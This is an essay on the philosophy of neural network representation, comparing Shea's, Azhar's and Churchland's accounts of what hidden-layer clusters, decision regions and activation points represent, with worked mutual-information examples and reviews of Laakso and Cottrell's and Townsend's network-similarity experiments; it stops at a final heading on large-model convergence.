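Shea justifies the conditions by what the content has to explain, which is the network's correct answers. The network treats points in one cluster alike, so the cluster's content should be something their inputs share. Different clusters should have different contents because the network treats their points differently. The content should also be relevant to the output classes, since otherwise it could not help explain correct answers. The designer decides what the output units stand for, and the hidden clusters get their content from their relevance to those classes.

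The rule may leave more than one candidate for what a region represents. Most letters with vowel sounds are also vowel letters, and spelling has causal connections with pronunciation, so the third condition doesn't clearly exclude "this is a vowel letter". The *u* in "queen" is a vowel letter with a consonant sound, so its position in activation space would help to decide between that candidate and "this has a vowel sound". If the training words included no such cases, the rule could not decide between them.

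The first condition is also strict. Suppose one consonant produces a point in the vowel cluster, but the network still pronounces it correctly. Dropping misclassified inputs does not remove this point, so the cluster's inputs are no longer all vowels. If the rule is read literally, the cluster must then represent a broader property or have no content. The rule probably has to allow some exceptions to be usable on real networks.

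### Natural properties

Shea considers a layer with one cluster of red samples and another of blue samples. The obvious contents are "red" and "blue". An analyst might instead propose "red or blue or green or yellow" for the first cluster and "red or blue or green or purple" for the second. Every sample would still have the property proposed for its cluster, and the two properties would still be different.

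A strict reading of "distinctive" already rules this proposal out, because the blue samples also have the first property. But it still allows "red or yellow" for the first cluster and "blue or purple" for the second, since all the red samples are red or yellow and none of the blue ones are.

Shea excludes such contents by allowing only natural properties, roughly those that can appear in laws of nature. Combining natural properties with "or" does not generally produce another natural property. Shea supports the distinction with Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue". Something is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but only "green" is a sensible guide to emeralds examined later. Shea attributes content in order to explain correct answers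 to new inputs, so the content needs to be a property that carries over from old cases to new ones.

Shea does not rely on any one theory of natural properties, but says Ruth Millikan's would be enough. Millikan holds that we can learn about a whole kind from a few members when something real connects all the members. Atoms of an element share an inner structure, members of a species have common ancestors, and printed copies of Magna Carta all derive from the same original.

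The restriction works well for a network that has memorised random labels. Inputs that share a label have no natural property in common, so the network's clusters would have no content, and its predictions on new inputs would be no better than chance.

It works less well when the designer chooses an unnatural class. Suppose a network learns to separate cats and lorries from everything else, and does so correctly for new inputs too. Its output unit means "cat or lorry" because the designer decided so. With complete neural collapse, cats and lorries would form a single cluster in the last hidden layer. The only obvious property that all and only these inputs share is "cat or lorry", which Shea's restriction excludes. The cluster would then have no content, even though it contributes to correct answers just as a cluster of cats would. Shea could reply that cats and lorries probably have separate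 clusters in earlier layers, but this doesn't help with the last layer.

### Azhar's rule for decision regions

Azhar uses a statistical rule, so a few stray inputs do not prevent a region from having content. The rule draws on Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), which argues that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even if an object from another class caused it on a given occasion.

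Townsend sets out Azhar's version. For a class *x* and a region *y*, *p*(*x*) is the share of all inputs that belong to the class, *p*(*y*) is the share that fall in the region, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that do both. If class and region were unrelated, *p*(*x*, *y*) would equal *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). The pair's contribution to the mutual information is

*p*(*x*, *y*) log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

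The contribution of a class and a region is positive if inputs of the class fall in the region more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. The sum of these contributions over all pairs is the mutual information between classes and regions. A region's content is that an input of class *x* has occurred, where *x* is the class with the largest contribution for that region.

In Azhar's hypothetical network, five of the ten inputs are in class A and five are in class B. The first region contains all five A inputs and the misclassified B input. For A and the first region, *p*(*x*, *y*) is 0.5, whereas it would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if class and region were independent. This pair therefore contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.37 to the mutual information.

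| Class and region | Inputs | *p*(*x*, *y*) | Chance value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first region | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| B, first region | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.16 |
| A, second region | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, second region | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The first region represents A and the second represents B. The total is 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect separation.

The rule also gives a sensible result for a region that contains every input. Then *p*(*y*) is 1, all the contributions are zero, and the rule picks no class. The decision region of the untrained network that put all 10,000 test images into one class would therefore have no content.

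#### Rare and common classes

Townsend calls each contribution "pointwise mutual information", but that name usually refers to the logarithm without the weighting by *p*(*x*, *y*). The unweighted measure favours rare classes. Suppose 100 inputs consist of 50 As, 49 Bs and a single C, and a region contains 40 As, the C and no Bs. The unweighted measure gives A a value of 0.96 and C a value of 1.29, so the region would represent C even though 40 of its 41 inputs are As. With the weighting, A contributes 0.39 and C only 0.01.

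The weighting makes content depend on how common each class is. Suppose classes A, B and C are equally common, and a region contains all of A, 90% of B and none of C. A contributes 0.22 and B contributes 0.15, so the region represents A. If B instead makes up 60% of the inputs, with A and C at 20% each, A's contribution falls to 0.09 while B's stays at about 0.15. The region now represents B, although the network has not changed. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs to specify whether the probabilities come from the training set, a test set or the inputs the network receives in use.

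Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) argue in *Category learning in deep neural networks* that training a classifier implies maximising the mutual information between the categories and the network's internal activity, which gives some independent reason to use this measure. But a high total for mutual information doesn't determine which description of a region's inputs is the region's content.

### The disjunction problem

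If both A and B inputs can produce points in a region, we need a reason to say that the region represents "A" rather than "A or B". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Cash illustrates it in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations* with a woman who has learned to recognise kangaroos, but whose kangaroo representation is activated by a wallaby. On the simplest causal theory, a representation represents whatever can cause it, so hers represents "kangaroo or wallaby", which is true of the wallaby. The same reasoning applies to any other cause, so no representation could be false.

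The disjunction problem is closely related to the problem of explaining false beliefs, but the two may not be identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of asking someone what kind of animal is named Fido. The question can cause a thought about dogs, so a causal theory has to explain why the thought isn't partly about questions, even though nobody in this case believes anything false.

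#### Using the training period

One reply, which Cash traces to Fred Dretske, is that only causes from the learning period determine content. If the woman's teacher showed her only kangaroos, the representation means "kangaroo" and is false if a wallaby later activates it. Fodor objects that a wallaby would also have activated the representation if she had seen one during that period, so it was linked to both animals all along.

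This objection is weaker for a network with supervised training. If the training set had included a wallaby with the label "not a kangaroo", backpropagation would have changed the weights, and the trained network might not have responded to the wallaby. But this assumes the wallaby would have had that label, which depends on what the designer wanted the network to learn.

Shea makes a similar point about Fodor's own solution. Fodor proposes that wallabies activate the representation only because kangaroos do, while kangaroos would activate it even if wallabies did not. Shea accepts that something like this may be true of a trained network's outputs, but argues that it would be true because the designer trained the network to respond to kangaroos. The designer's intentions would therefore still determine the content.

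Cash prefers to treat content as a description that depends on the contrasts in training. If the only other animals in the lessons were walruses, the woman's representation might mean "an animal that hops on its back legs". That description fits a wallaby, even if she has never seen one. Similarly, a network that learned to separate faces from furniture might have a region whose content is closer to "something round with two dark spots" than to "face".

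Shea's requirement that a property be distinctive has a similar effect, because it makes a cluster's content depend on what the other clusters contain. But Cash's approach also needs a limit on which descriptions are allowed. Without one, an analyst can usually find a description that covers both the right and the wrong inputs, and every mistake would then count as a correct application of a vaguer content.

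#### Testing Azhar's rule on disjunctions

Azhar states that the preprint offers a new solution to the disjunction problem, and that the solution depends on the precise nature of the preprint's causal-informational framework. One can test the formula by treating "A or B" as another candidate class.

In the network with ten inputs, the rule passes this test easily, and the first region still represents A. Every input is an A or a B, so "A or B" has a probability of 1 and contributes 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.6) = 0.

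The outcome changes with the three equally common classes, where the region catches all of A, 90% of B and none of C.

| Candidate | Share that falls in the region | Contribution | Without the weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| B | 90% | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| A or B | 95% | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| A, or a B that falls in this region | 100% | 0.42 | 0.66 |

"A or B" scores 0.37 and "A" scores 0.22. If the region included fewer than about 58% of the Bs, "A" would score higher. The rule is therefore better than the simplest causal theory, on which a single B would make the content disjunctive.

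The candidate in the last row poses a more serious difficulty. It describes exactly the inputs that fall in the region, so none of them could make it false, and such a candidate always gets the highest possible contribution. For any class, *p*(*x*, *y*) can't exceed *p*(*y*), and the ratio inside the logarithm can't exceed 1/*p*(*y*). The maximum is therefore *p*(*y*) log₂[1/*p*(*y*)], which this candidate reaches. Even in the network with ten inputs, "an A, or the B that falls here" contributes 0.44, more than A's 0.37.

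Without the weighting, "A" scores higher than "A or B", but the problem remains because any class that falls entirely in the region gets the same value of 0.66. Such classes include the last candidate and even a single A input treated as its own class.

The answer depends on which classes are allowed as candidates. As Townsend presents the rule, it compares only the network's input classes, so "A or B" is never a candidate. This avoids the problem only because someone has already chosen the classes. If the list contains only individual speech sounds, for example, no region can represent vowels in general.

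Shea's natural properties would be one way to restrict the list. *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (Heemskerk, 2024) proposes another, called maxMI, in which a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. The representation's function within the larger system limits the candidates to those that could help to explain a capacity, such as recognising faces. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass, 2020) also offers an information-theoretic solution to the disjunction problem.

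Different statistical measures can also favour different candidates. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* describes Chris Eliasmith's proposal that content depends both on how likely a response is given a stimulus and on how likely the stimulus is given the response. In the three-class example, the first measure favours "A", because an A always falls in the region, while an "A or B" does so 95% of the time. The second favours "A or B", because an input in the region is certain to be an A or a B but has only a 53% chance of being an A.

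#### The problem of distance

A second problem for causal theories is determining which cause in the chain a region represents. A cat reflects light into a camera, the camera produces a pattern of pixel values, and those values affect the hidden layer. A region that responds to cats therefore also responds to cat-shaped patterns of light and to certain pixel patterns.

Azhar's formula can't distinguish between these causes. If every photograph in the set has its own pixel pattern, "photographs of cats" and "pixel patterns produced by cats" refer to exactly the same inputs, so all their probabilities are equal, and so are their contributions.

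This difficulty extends beyond Azhar's formula. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) examined eight basic theories that define content only by probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the problem of distance, but none could handle both. This is strong evidence that a theory of content needs something besides probabilities. Shea's theory goes beyond probabilities by requiring a natural property and by taking the outputs to be about the things the designer had in mind.

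### Content from the arrangement of points

Churchland, O'Brien and Opie look for content in the relations among activation points. O'Brien and Opie explain the idea with weather maps, where lines called isobars connect places with equal air pressure. Where the lines are close together, pressure changes quickly from place to place. The spacing of the lines corresponds to the steepness of the pressure gradient in the atmosphere, even though the map itself has no pressure gradient.

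This is a structural resemblance, as O'Brien and Opie define it. A set of vehicles structurally resembles a set of objects if we can pair at least some of the vehicles one to one with objects, and at least some relations among the vehicles with relations among the objects, so that whenever one of these relations holds between vehicles, its partner holds between the corresponding objects. In a hidden layer, the vehicles are activation patterns and the relation is usually distance. In Cottrell's face network, for instance, photographs of one person produce patterns closer together than photographs of different people do, so nearness corresponds to similarity between faces.

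The definition requires only that some vehicles have counterparts and some relations carry over. If every vehicle has a counterpart and all the relations carry over, the resemblance is stronger and is called a homomorphism. If the pairing is also one to one and the two sets have the same organisation, the resemblance is strongest and is called an isomorphism. O'Brien and Opie consider isomorphism too strict a requirement.

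#### Why resemblance needs a pairing

A weak resemblance is easy to find if the analyst can choose the pairing. Suppose the classes are cats, dogs and lorries, and the three class averages in a hidden layer are at different distances from one another. The analyst can always assign the classes to the averages so that the most similar classes are closest together and the least similar are furthest apart. Such a match is no evidence that the network has learned anything about the classes.

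More classes make an accidental match less likely. Four classes have six distances between them, which can be ranked in 720 orders, and there are 24 ways to assign the classes. If all orders were equally likely, some assignment would match about once in 30 times. With five classes, this falls to once in 30,240.

The obvious remedy is to fix the pairing in advance by checking which inputs produce which points. A point then stands for a cat because a photograph of a cat produced it, and its position relative to other points represents how cats compare with other things. But what a point represents now depends partly on what caused it, so the disjunction problem also applies to the structural account.

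This dependence is especially clear in complete neural collapse, where all the class averages are equally far apart. The classes can then swap places in any way without changing the distances, so the arrangement of the averages alone can't determine which one stands for cats and which for lorries.

#### Prototypes and differences within a region

In Churchland's account, each category has a prototype, which is its characteristic activation point. An analyst can estimate the prototype by averaging the points of the category's members. The relative positions of the prototypes reflect similarities between the categories. A point's distance from its category's prototype reflects how much the input differs from a typical member. A point on the border between two regions represents something ambiguous.

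Two points in one region can therefore have different contents. In a network that classifies colours, one point might be close to the prototype for red and another close to the border with yellow. Both mean "red" on Azhar's account, but on Churchland's the first means something like "a typical red" and the second "a red that is nearly yellow". The same applies to points in the face region produced by photographs of two different people.

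According to Shea and Azhar, a region's content does not depend on its relations to other regions. Shea holds that the clusters in two networks can have the same contents even if they are arranged differently. On the structural account, moving the cluster for dogs could slightly change the content of the cluster for cats, because it changes how similar the network represents dogs and cats as being.

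Townsend gives an argument for assigning content to points. A network multiplies and adds the activations of a particular pattern, and never operates on a cluster or decision region as a whole. If content is supposed to help cause the network's behaviour, the pattern is a better candidate for the vehicle than the region. Townsend also gives the possible reply that every point in a region is a vehicle and all have the same content. The argument therefore counts against treating the region itself as the vehicle, but not against assigning one content to all its points.

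Laakso and Cottrell observed that points in trained networks often crowd towards the edges of the activation space. A prototype may therefore lie close to a corner, rather than near the centre of its region as in Churchland's diagrams. Points beyond the prototype might belong to inputs that simply drive the units harder, so distance from it doesn't always measure how typical an input is.

The distances between points in the hidden layer also depend on the task. Townsend trained networks on the same reflectance spectra to classify either hue or lightness. The average correlation between distances in the input layer and distances in the hidden layer was 0.20 to 0.30 for hue and 0.69 to 0.76 for lightness, so the networks that learned hue had rearranged the inputs much more. An analyst who finds that the hidden layer resembles the world should check how much of the resemblance was already in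 the inputs, especially for a task like lightness.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that category learning also systematically expands the space near category boundaries. Two colours on opposite sides of a boundary can end up further apart than two colours on the same side whose spectra differ just as much, which distorts the physical differences. But people who have learned a category also tend to notice differences across its boundary more easily, so the expansion might improve the match with colours as people judge them. The structural account has to specify whether the network represents spectra or colours as people judge them before anyone can decide whether the distances are accurate.

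### What counts as misrepresentation

On Shea's account, a hidden layer misrepresents an input that falls in a cluster but lacks the property the cluster represents. The output is usually wrong too, but it can be right. Suppose a network's only task is to decide whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and one of its hidden clusters represents bearded faces. A photograph of a clean-shaven man in a dark scarf produces a point in that cluster, and the network correctly answers "man", even though the hidden layer has misrepresented him as bearded. Shea calls this a fortuitously corrected mistake, and accepts that the contents of the clusters cannot explain why the answer was right.

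Conversely, if a photograph of a bearded woman falls in the same cluster, the hidden layer correctly represents her as bearded, but the network wrongly answers "man". On Shea's account, a mistake can therefore occur either before or after the hidden layer.

Azhar's account leads to different conclusions about both photographs. If the two decision regions represent "man" and "woman", the man in the scarf falls in the correct region and the bearded woman in the wrong one. As long as each region's content matches its output class, the hidden layer misrepresents an input exactly when the network misclassifies it, so the hidden layer can't make a mistake that the network later corrects.

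On this account, a region can misrepresent most of its inputs. Suppose there are 80 As and 20 Bs, and the region for B contains 15 Bs and 20 As. B contributes 0.16 and A contributes −0.10, so the region represents B, although 20 of its 35 inputs are As. This seems reasonable, because a smoke alarm can indicate fire even if burnt toast sets it off more often.

The rule has a stranger result for a network that gets every answer wrong. If all the As fall in the region with output B and all the Bs in the region with output A, the first region has the content "A" and the second has the content "B". The hidden layer would then represent every input correctly, and only the outputs would be wrong. This might be the right description if somebody had accidentally swapped the output labels. It is harder to accept for a network that had learned the wrong answers, because later processing would treat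 every A as a B.

On the structural account, errors can be a matter of degree. A photograph of one person might produce a point in the face region that is closer to someone else's prototype than to that person's own. The network would then correctly represent the photograph as a face, but as more like the other person than it is. Similarly, the man in the scarf would produce a point closer to those of bearded men than his appearance justifies.

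This verdict again requires a pairing that doesn't come from the arrangement itself. If a point represented whatever best matched its position, the man's point would accurately represent some bearded man. It misrepresents him only if his photograph, by causing the activity, determines whom the point is about.

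## Checking whether other networks form the same regions

Shea, Azhar and Churchland each explain how regions or points get their content within a single network. But one reason for studying regions was to find something that networks with different weights have in common. If a region in one network has the content "face", a network with more hidden units should be able to have a region with that content too.

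### The problem of spaces with different dimensions

Two people can both think that dogs bark, although no two brains have the same neurons and connections. In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that Churchland's state-space semantics could not account for this. In Churchland's early examples, each axis of the activation space stood for a property, such as the strength of light in a certain range of wavelengths, and two concepts were similar if they had similar positions in the same space. But two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. Deciding whether they do requires knowing when two contents are identical, which Fodor and Lepore called "the old semantic identity problem back again".

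They also objected that the theory made the content of each thought depend on the contents of all the person's other thoughts. If so, they argued, people with different beliefs could never share a thought, and communication and language learning would be impossible.

Comparing networks is harder when they differ in size, because their activation spaces have different numbers of axes. Shea reports that Fodor and Lepore later argued that adding a unit must add a semantic dimension, if the axes have any content at all. A space for things that are wet and drinkable would then differ in content from a space for things that are wet, drinkable and H₂O.

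### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that nobody needs to match the axes. They accepted that a point's content depends on its relations to other points, but denied that these relations are impossible to compare. Their method has four steps:

1. Present the same inputs to both trained networks and record the hidden activity.
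2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activation points.
3. Put the two lists of distances in the same order, so that each row refers to the same pair of inputs.
4. Correlate the lists.

For *m* inputs, each list contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, however many units the layers have. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling all the points leaves the correlation unchanged, but rescaling a single unit can change it.

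The 1998 paper correlated the distances themselves. In a longer version from 2000, Laakso and Cottrell ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart and compared the rankings using Guttman's point alienation, a statistic that is +1 if the rankings match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Shea mistakenly calls it the "Guzman Point Alienation measure".

The table shows the method applied to the example network and to an invented network with three hidden units. The invented network's activation points are A1 (0.9, −0.8, 0.6), A2 (0.7, −0.8, 0.9), B1 (−0.8, 0.9, 0.7) and B2 (−0.9, 0.7, 0.9).

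| Pair | Distance, two units | Rank | Distance, three units | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A2 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.36 | 2 |
| B1–B2 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| A2–B1 | 2.33 | 3 | 2.28 | 4 |
| A1–B1 | 2.34 | 4 | 2.41 | 6 |
| A1–B2 | 2.40 | 5 | 2.36 | 5 |
| A2–B2 | 2.41 | 6 | 2.19 | 3 |

The correlation between the distances is 0.996, but the rank correlation is 0.54. Both networks separate the As from the Bs by a large distance, which is enough to produce the 0.996. The lower rank correlation shows that the finer arrangement differs between the networks. Two networks can therefore score close to 1 with little in common beyond having the same clusters.

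### The first colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples from the Munsell system, a standard scheme for classifying colours, into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs came from the samples' reflectance spectra. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the inputs in four ways:

- The "real" encoding used 12 measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
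- The "binary" encoding wrote each of the 12 as an eight-digit binary number, which gave 96 inputs.
- The "Gaussian" encoding represented each measurement as a bump of activity across five units.
- The "sequential" encoding ignored the light and gave each sample a three-digit number from 001 to 627.

They trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the first three encodings were above 0.8, and those between these networks and the ones with the sequential encoding were somewhat lower.

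A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among those with three or more, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 for both the real and the sequential encoding. The correlation between hidden layer and input was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers did not simply reproduce the arrangement of the inputs.

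This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrange the same inputs similarly. The evidence about different senses is weaker. Three of the "species" received inputs with similar structures, since the real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding differed greatly, and in the second experiment its networks had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those trained on the real encoding. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably explains this low figure. The sequential numbers also contained part of the answer, because the samples were numbered in order of colour.

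The common structure does not seem to be in the weights. Townsend reports that O'Brien and Opie compared the weights of a group of colour networks and found no systematic correlation. In one network with three hidden units and three hues, though, the weights leading into each hidden unit resembled the average spectrum of one hue. Townsend looked for the same pattern in networks for five hues. In networks with five hidden units, only some of the units showed it, and there was no clear match in networks with two, three, four or 25 hidden units.

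### What a match says about content

Churchland adopted the method in 1998 and revised state-space semantics to fit it. In the revised theory, a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points that have content and on its causal relations to features of the world, and no longer on its position along the axes. Churchland imagined joining the prototypes with lines to make a solid shape. Two networks that sort faces into four families could then have the same shape in different positions and orientations.

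Churchland also gave a formula for the similarity of two such shapes:

similarity = 1 − the average of |*AB* − *A*′*B*′| / (*AB* + *A*′*B*′),

where *AB* is the distance between two prototypes in one network and *A*′*B*′ is the corresponding distance in the other. Unlike a correlation, this score depends on scale. If every distance in the second network is twice as long, each fraction is 1/3 and the similarity is 0.67, although the shapes are identical. Townsend compared the two methods and also preferred Laakso and Cottrell's.

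According to Churchland, two of these shapes usually fit together in only one way, so no common reference point is necessary. A brain-imaging study by Raizada and Connolly, which Townsend describes, gives this some support. They had records of brain activity from six people for eight kinds of stimulus. For each person, they ignored the labels, tried all 40,320 ways of assigning them, and chose the one that best matched the average arrangement in the other people. They identified 44 of the 48 patterns correctly. This method can't work after complete neural collapse, because every assignment then fits equally well.

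In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied to the idea that semantics could rely on similarity of meaning if there was no workable account of sameness of meaning. They argued that it makes no sense to call two contents similar unless they could also be identical, and they repeated the argument about dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty from the same exchange. A traditional theory of meaning has to derive a sentence's truth conditions from the meanings of its parts, and it is unclear how similarity alone could determine what those parts refer to.

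Shea agrees that similarity requires the possibility of identity, but argues that the method allows for identity. Two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would get a perfect score, even if this almost never happens in practice. Shea replies to the objection about dimensions that Fodor and Lepore still assume that each unit stands for a property. If the clusters carry the content instead, two layers with different numbers of units can have the same clusters and the same contents.

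Shea's first reply shows that a perfect match is possible, but not that perfectly matched networks have the same content. If one network sorts ten kinds of animal and another sorts ten kinds of vehicle, complete neural collapse gives their class averages the same arrangement. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by comparing only networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs. But someone still has to decide that the outputs mean the same thing, so the method only extends an agreement about content from the output layer to the hidden layer.

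With that restriction, Shea considers a high score sufficient for shared content but not necessary. The score would be lower if two networks had clusters with the same contents in different arrangements, or if they shared only some of their clusters. Shea also notes that a high score does not prove that the networks have clusters, because they might spread the inputs out in the same way without gaps.

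Francisco Calvo Garzón raised three objections in 2003. One, which Shea accepts, was that the score would be low for networks that have the same contents in different arrangements. Another was that the method requires identical inputs, whereas people learn the same concepts from different examples. Townsend replies that we can compare the prototypes instead, since two networks can both have an average for "red" even if they received none of the same red samples.

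The third objection is that people differ in what else they know. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their patterns of activity for "grandmother" will probably have very different relations to their other patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by functional relations between brain states. Comparing prototypes doesn't solve it, because the prototypes could be in different places. Shea's theory is less vulnerable, since it doesn't count a cluster's relations to other clusters as part of that cluster's content.

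### Face networks of different sizes

Townsend extended the method by calculating separate scores for three sets of distances: between all activation points, between the class averages, and between points of the same class. The first networks he tested learned to name people in photographs, with one output unit per person. The CAFE collection had eight photographs of each of 10 people, and the Yale collection had 11 photographs of each of 15 people. For each collection, he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 with 5 to 25.

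| Distances compared | 80 units, CAFE | 80 units, Yale | 5–25 units, CAFE | 5–25 units, Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Class averages | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Points of the same class | 0.66 | 0.87 | Below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks also learned to name people accurately. Their scores were high when Townsend compared all the points, but they showed almost no agreement about which people were similar.

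The separation between classes can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two networks agree only about which photographs show the same person. If all distances within a class are equal, the expected correlation over all points is

*r* = *p* / (*p* + *s*²),

where *p* is the share of pairs that belong to the same class. To get *s*, divide the standard deviation of the distances between classes by the gap between the average distances between and within classes. In CAFE, 280 of the 3,160 pairs show the same person, so *p* is 0.089. If *s* is 0.135, *r* is 0.83, the score that Townsend found for the smaller networks.

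The same calculation applies to Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks. With five classes of roughly equal size, *p* is about 0.2, and an *s* of 0.12 gives a correlation of 0.93. Their overall scores therefore do not show that the networks represented the same hues as similar. The scores are better evidence of shared clusters, which fit Shea's theory more than Churchland's.

The 80-unit networks did arrange people similarly, but training may not be the reason. A layer with random weights roughly preserves the relative distances between its inputs, and does so more accurately with more units. Ignoring the activation function, the typical error is about 1/√(2*n*) for *n* units, which is 32% for five units and 8% for 80. Two untrained 80-unit networks could therefore produce quite similar arrangements just because they received the same photographs. Comparing untrained networks of both sizes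 would test this. The smaller networks also differed from one another in size, which may have lowered their scores.

Townsend doubts that the arrangement matches human judgements of facial similarity. It also did not necessarily separate men from women, whereas Cottrell's network did. Cottrell's network was trained differently. Its hidden layer first learned to reproduce the photographs without labels, and supervised training then set only the weights from the hidden layer to the outputs. Its male and female regions therefore formed before any labels were used.

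### Colour networks and the Munsell system

Townsend then trained three groups of networks on the 627 Munsell samples, with 61 measurements per sample. One group classified hue, another lightness and the third saturation, which is how vivid a colour is. The table gives the average results, with agreement measured between every pair of networks in a group.

| | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
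| Classes | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Networks | 120 | 120 | 105 |
| Hidden units | 2–25 | 2–25 | 5–25 |
| Accuracy on all samples | 99.9% | 98.4% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on new samples | 99.4% | 97.4% | 80.9% |
| Agreement, all points | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Agreement, class averages | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Agreement, points of the same class | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Match with the Munsell system | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

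(For lightness, the text of the thesis gives slightly higher accuracies of 99.0% and 98.2%.)

Unlike the small face networks, these networks had closely matching arrangements of class averages. The similarity also depended on the task. When Townsend compared networks from different groups on the same inputs, the correlation was 0.17 between hue and lightness networks, 0.33 between lightness and saturation networks, and 0.57 between hue and saturation networks. The shared inputs therefore can't fully explain the high scores within each group.

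To measure the match with the Munsell system, Townsend described each task independently of the networks, placing the five hues at equal intervals around a circle and the lightness and saturation levels along straight lines. He then correlated the distances between these positions with the distances between the class averages in each hidden layer. Five equally spaced hues have only two distances between them, one for neighbours and one for all other pairs, so a high score requires little more than that neighbouring hues are closer together than other pairs.

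Townsend repeated the experiment with 1,269 samples, 421 measurements per sample and ten hues. The match with the Munsell system was 0.97 for each task. This is a more demanding test with ten hues because the circle has five different distances between hues. The networks trained on five hues also agreed with those trained on ten, with a correlation of 0.90 on the samples and hues they had in common, both for all points and for the class averages.

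Townsend offers this last comparison as an answer to Calvo Garzón's objection about identical inputs. It shows that networks with different encodings and numbers of classes can agree. But the larger set contained all the colour samples in the smaller one, so the comparison doesn't test whether networks trained on entirely different examples agree. Comparing averages from two sets with no samples in common would test that.

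### Whether structural resemblance explains more than regions do

Townsend concludes that structural resemblance explains these networks more comprehensively than clusters or mutual information do. The networks consistently placed orange-like reds near yellows and put the lightness levels in order, though nobody trained them to. Shea's and Azhar's theories assign content without reference to these relations, and so omit a robust property of the networks.

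The results show that the resemblance exists and recurs in networks of different sizes, but it is less clear how much of it training created. If two sets of distances both correlate strongly with a third, they must also correlate with each other. For lightness, the hidden class averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the input averages and 0.95 with the Munsell scale, so the input averages must already have had a correlation of at least about 0.67 with the Munsell scale. The minimum is also about 0.67 for saturation but only 0.38 for the five hues, so training may have contributed more to the resemblance for hue. Comparing the inputs directly with the Munsell system would show how much the hidden layer added.

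The results also don't show that the networks use the resemblance. A readout can classify correctly as long as each activation point falls on the right side of the decision boundaries, and many arrangements of the classes allow this. The small face networks identified people accurately even though the faces with similar activations differed from network to network. To defend structural resemblance by saying that each network captured a different aspect of facial similarity, someone would have to identify those aspects and show that they mattered.

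Townsend acknowledges that the colour networks do not explicitly use the relations between and within their classes. Robert Cummins calls such information unexploited content. Shea wants content to explain a network's correct answers, and relations that the network doesn't use can't explain them. Shea can therefore accept all of Townsend's measurements and still deny that the arrangement determines content. Azhar can accept them too, and suggests comparing networks by the distances between the centres of mass of their decision regions.

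Structural resemblance might better explain mistakes. If neighbouring hues have neighbouring regions, a slightly misplaced red should be classified as yellow or purple rather than green. Cluster labels alone do not predict this. The hue networks made too few mistakes for a good test, but the saturation networks got about 19% of new samples wrong. An analyst could check whether the distances between class averages predict which saturation levels the networks confuse, and whether moving the averages changes which levels they confuse.

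### How similarity scores can mislead

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis, a method very similar to Laakso and Cottrell's. They record the brain's response to each stimulus, make a table of how different the responses are from one another, and correlate it with the table for another person, another species or an artificial network. The method is popular partly because it doesn't require matching neurons to units.

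In 2022, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argued that this method can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism, and that such mistakes might explain contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble the visual systems of primates. For example, suppose every animal in a set of pictures has a rounded outline and every vehicle has straight edges. A network that responds to outlines and a brain that responds to kinds of object could then produce nearly the same table. Adding pictures of rounded vehicles would make their tables differ.

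Theiss and colleagues proved that networks with the same function can have very different tables, so a low score does not show that two networks compute different functions.

A high correlation can also hide a difference in shape. In *The topology of representational geometry* (2025), Brown and Farivar argued that comparing pairs of dissimilarities cannot capture the shape of a representational space, and turned to computational topology, which can detect features such as loops. For example, if one network spaces ten hues evenly around a full circle and another spaces them along three quarters of a circle, the correlation between their distances is 0.91. But in the second network the first and last hues are 2.7 times as far apart as neighbours are, so the hues no longer form a closed circle. Many of Townsend's scores are about this high.

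### Whether large models converge

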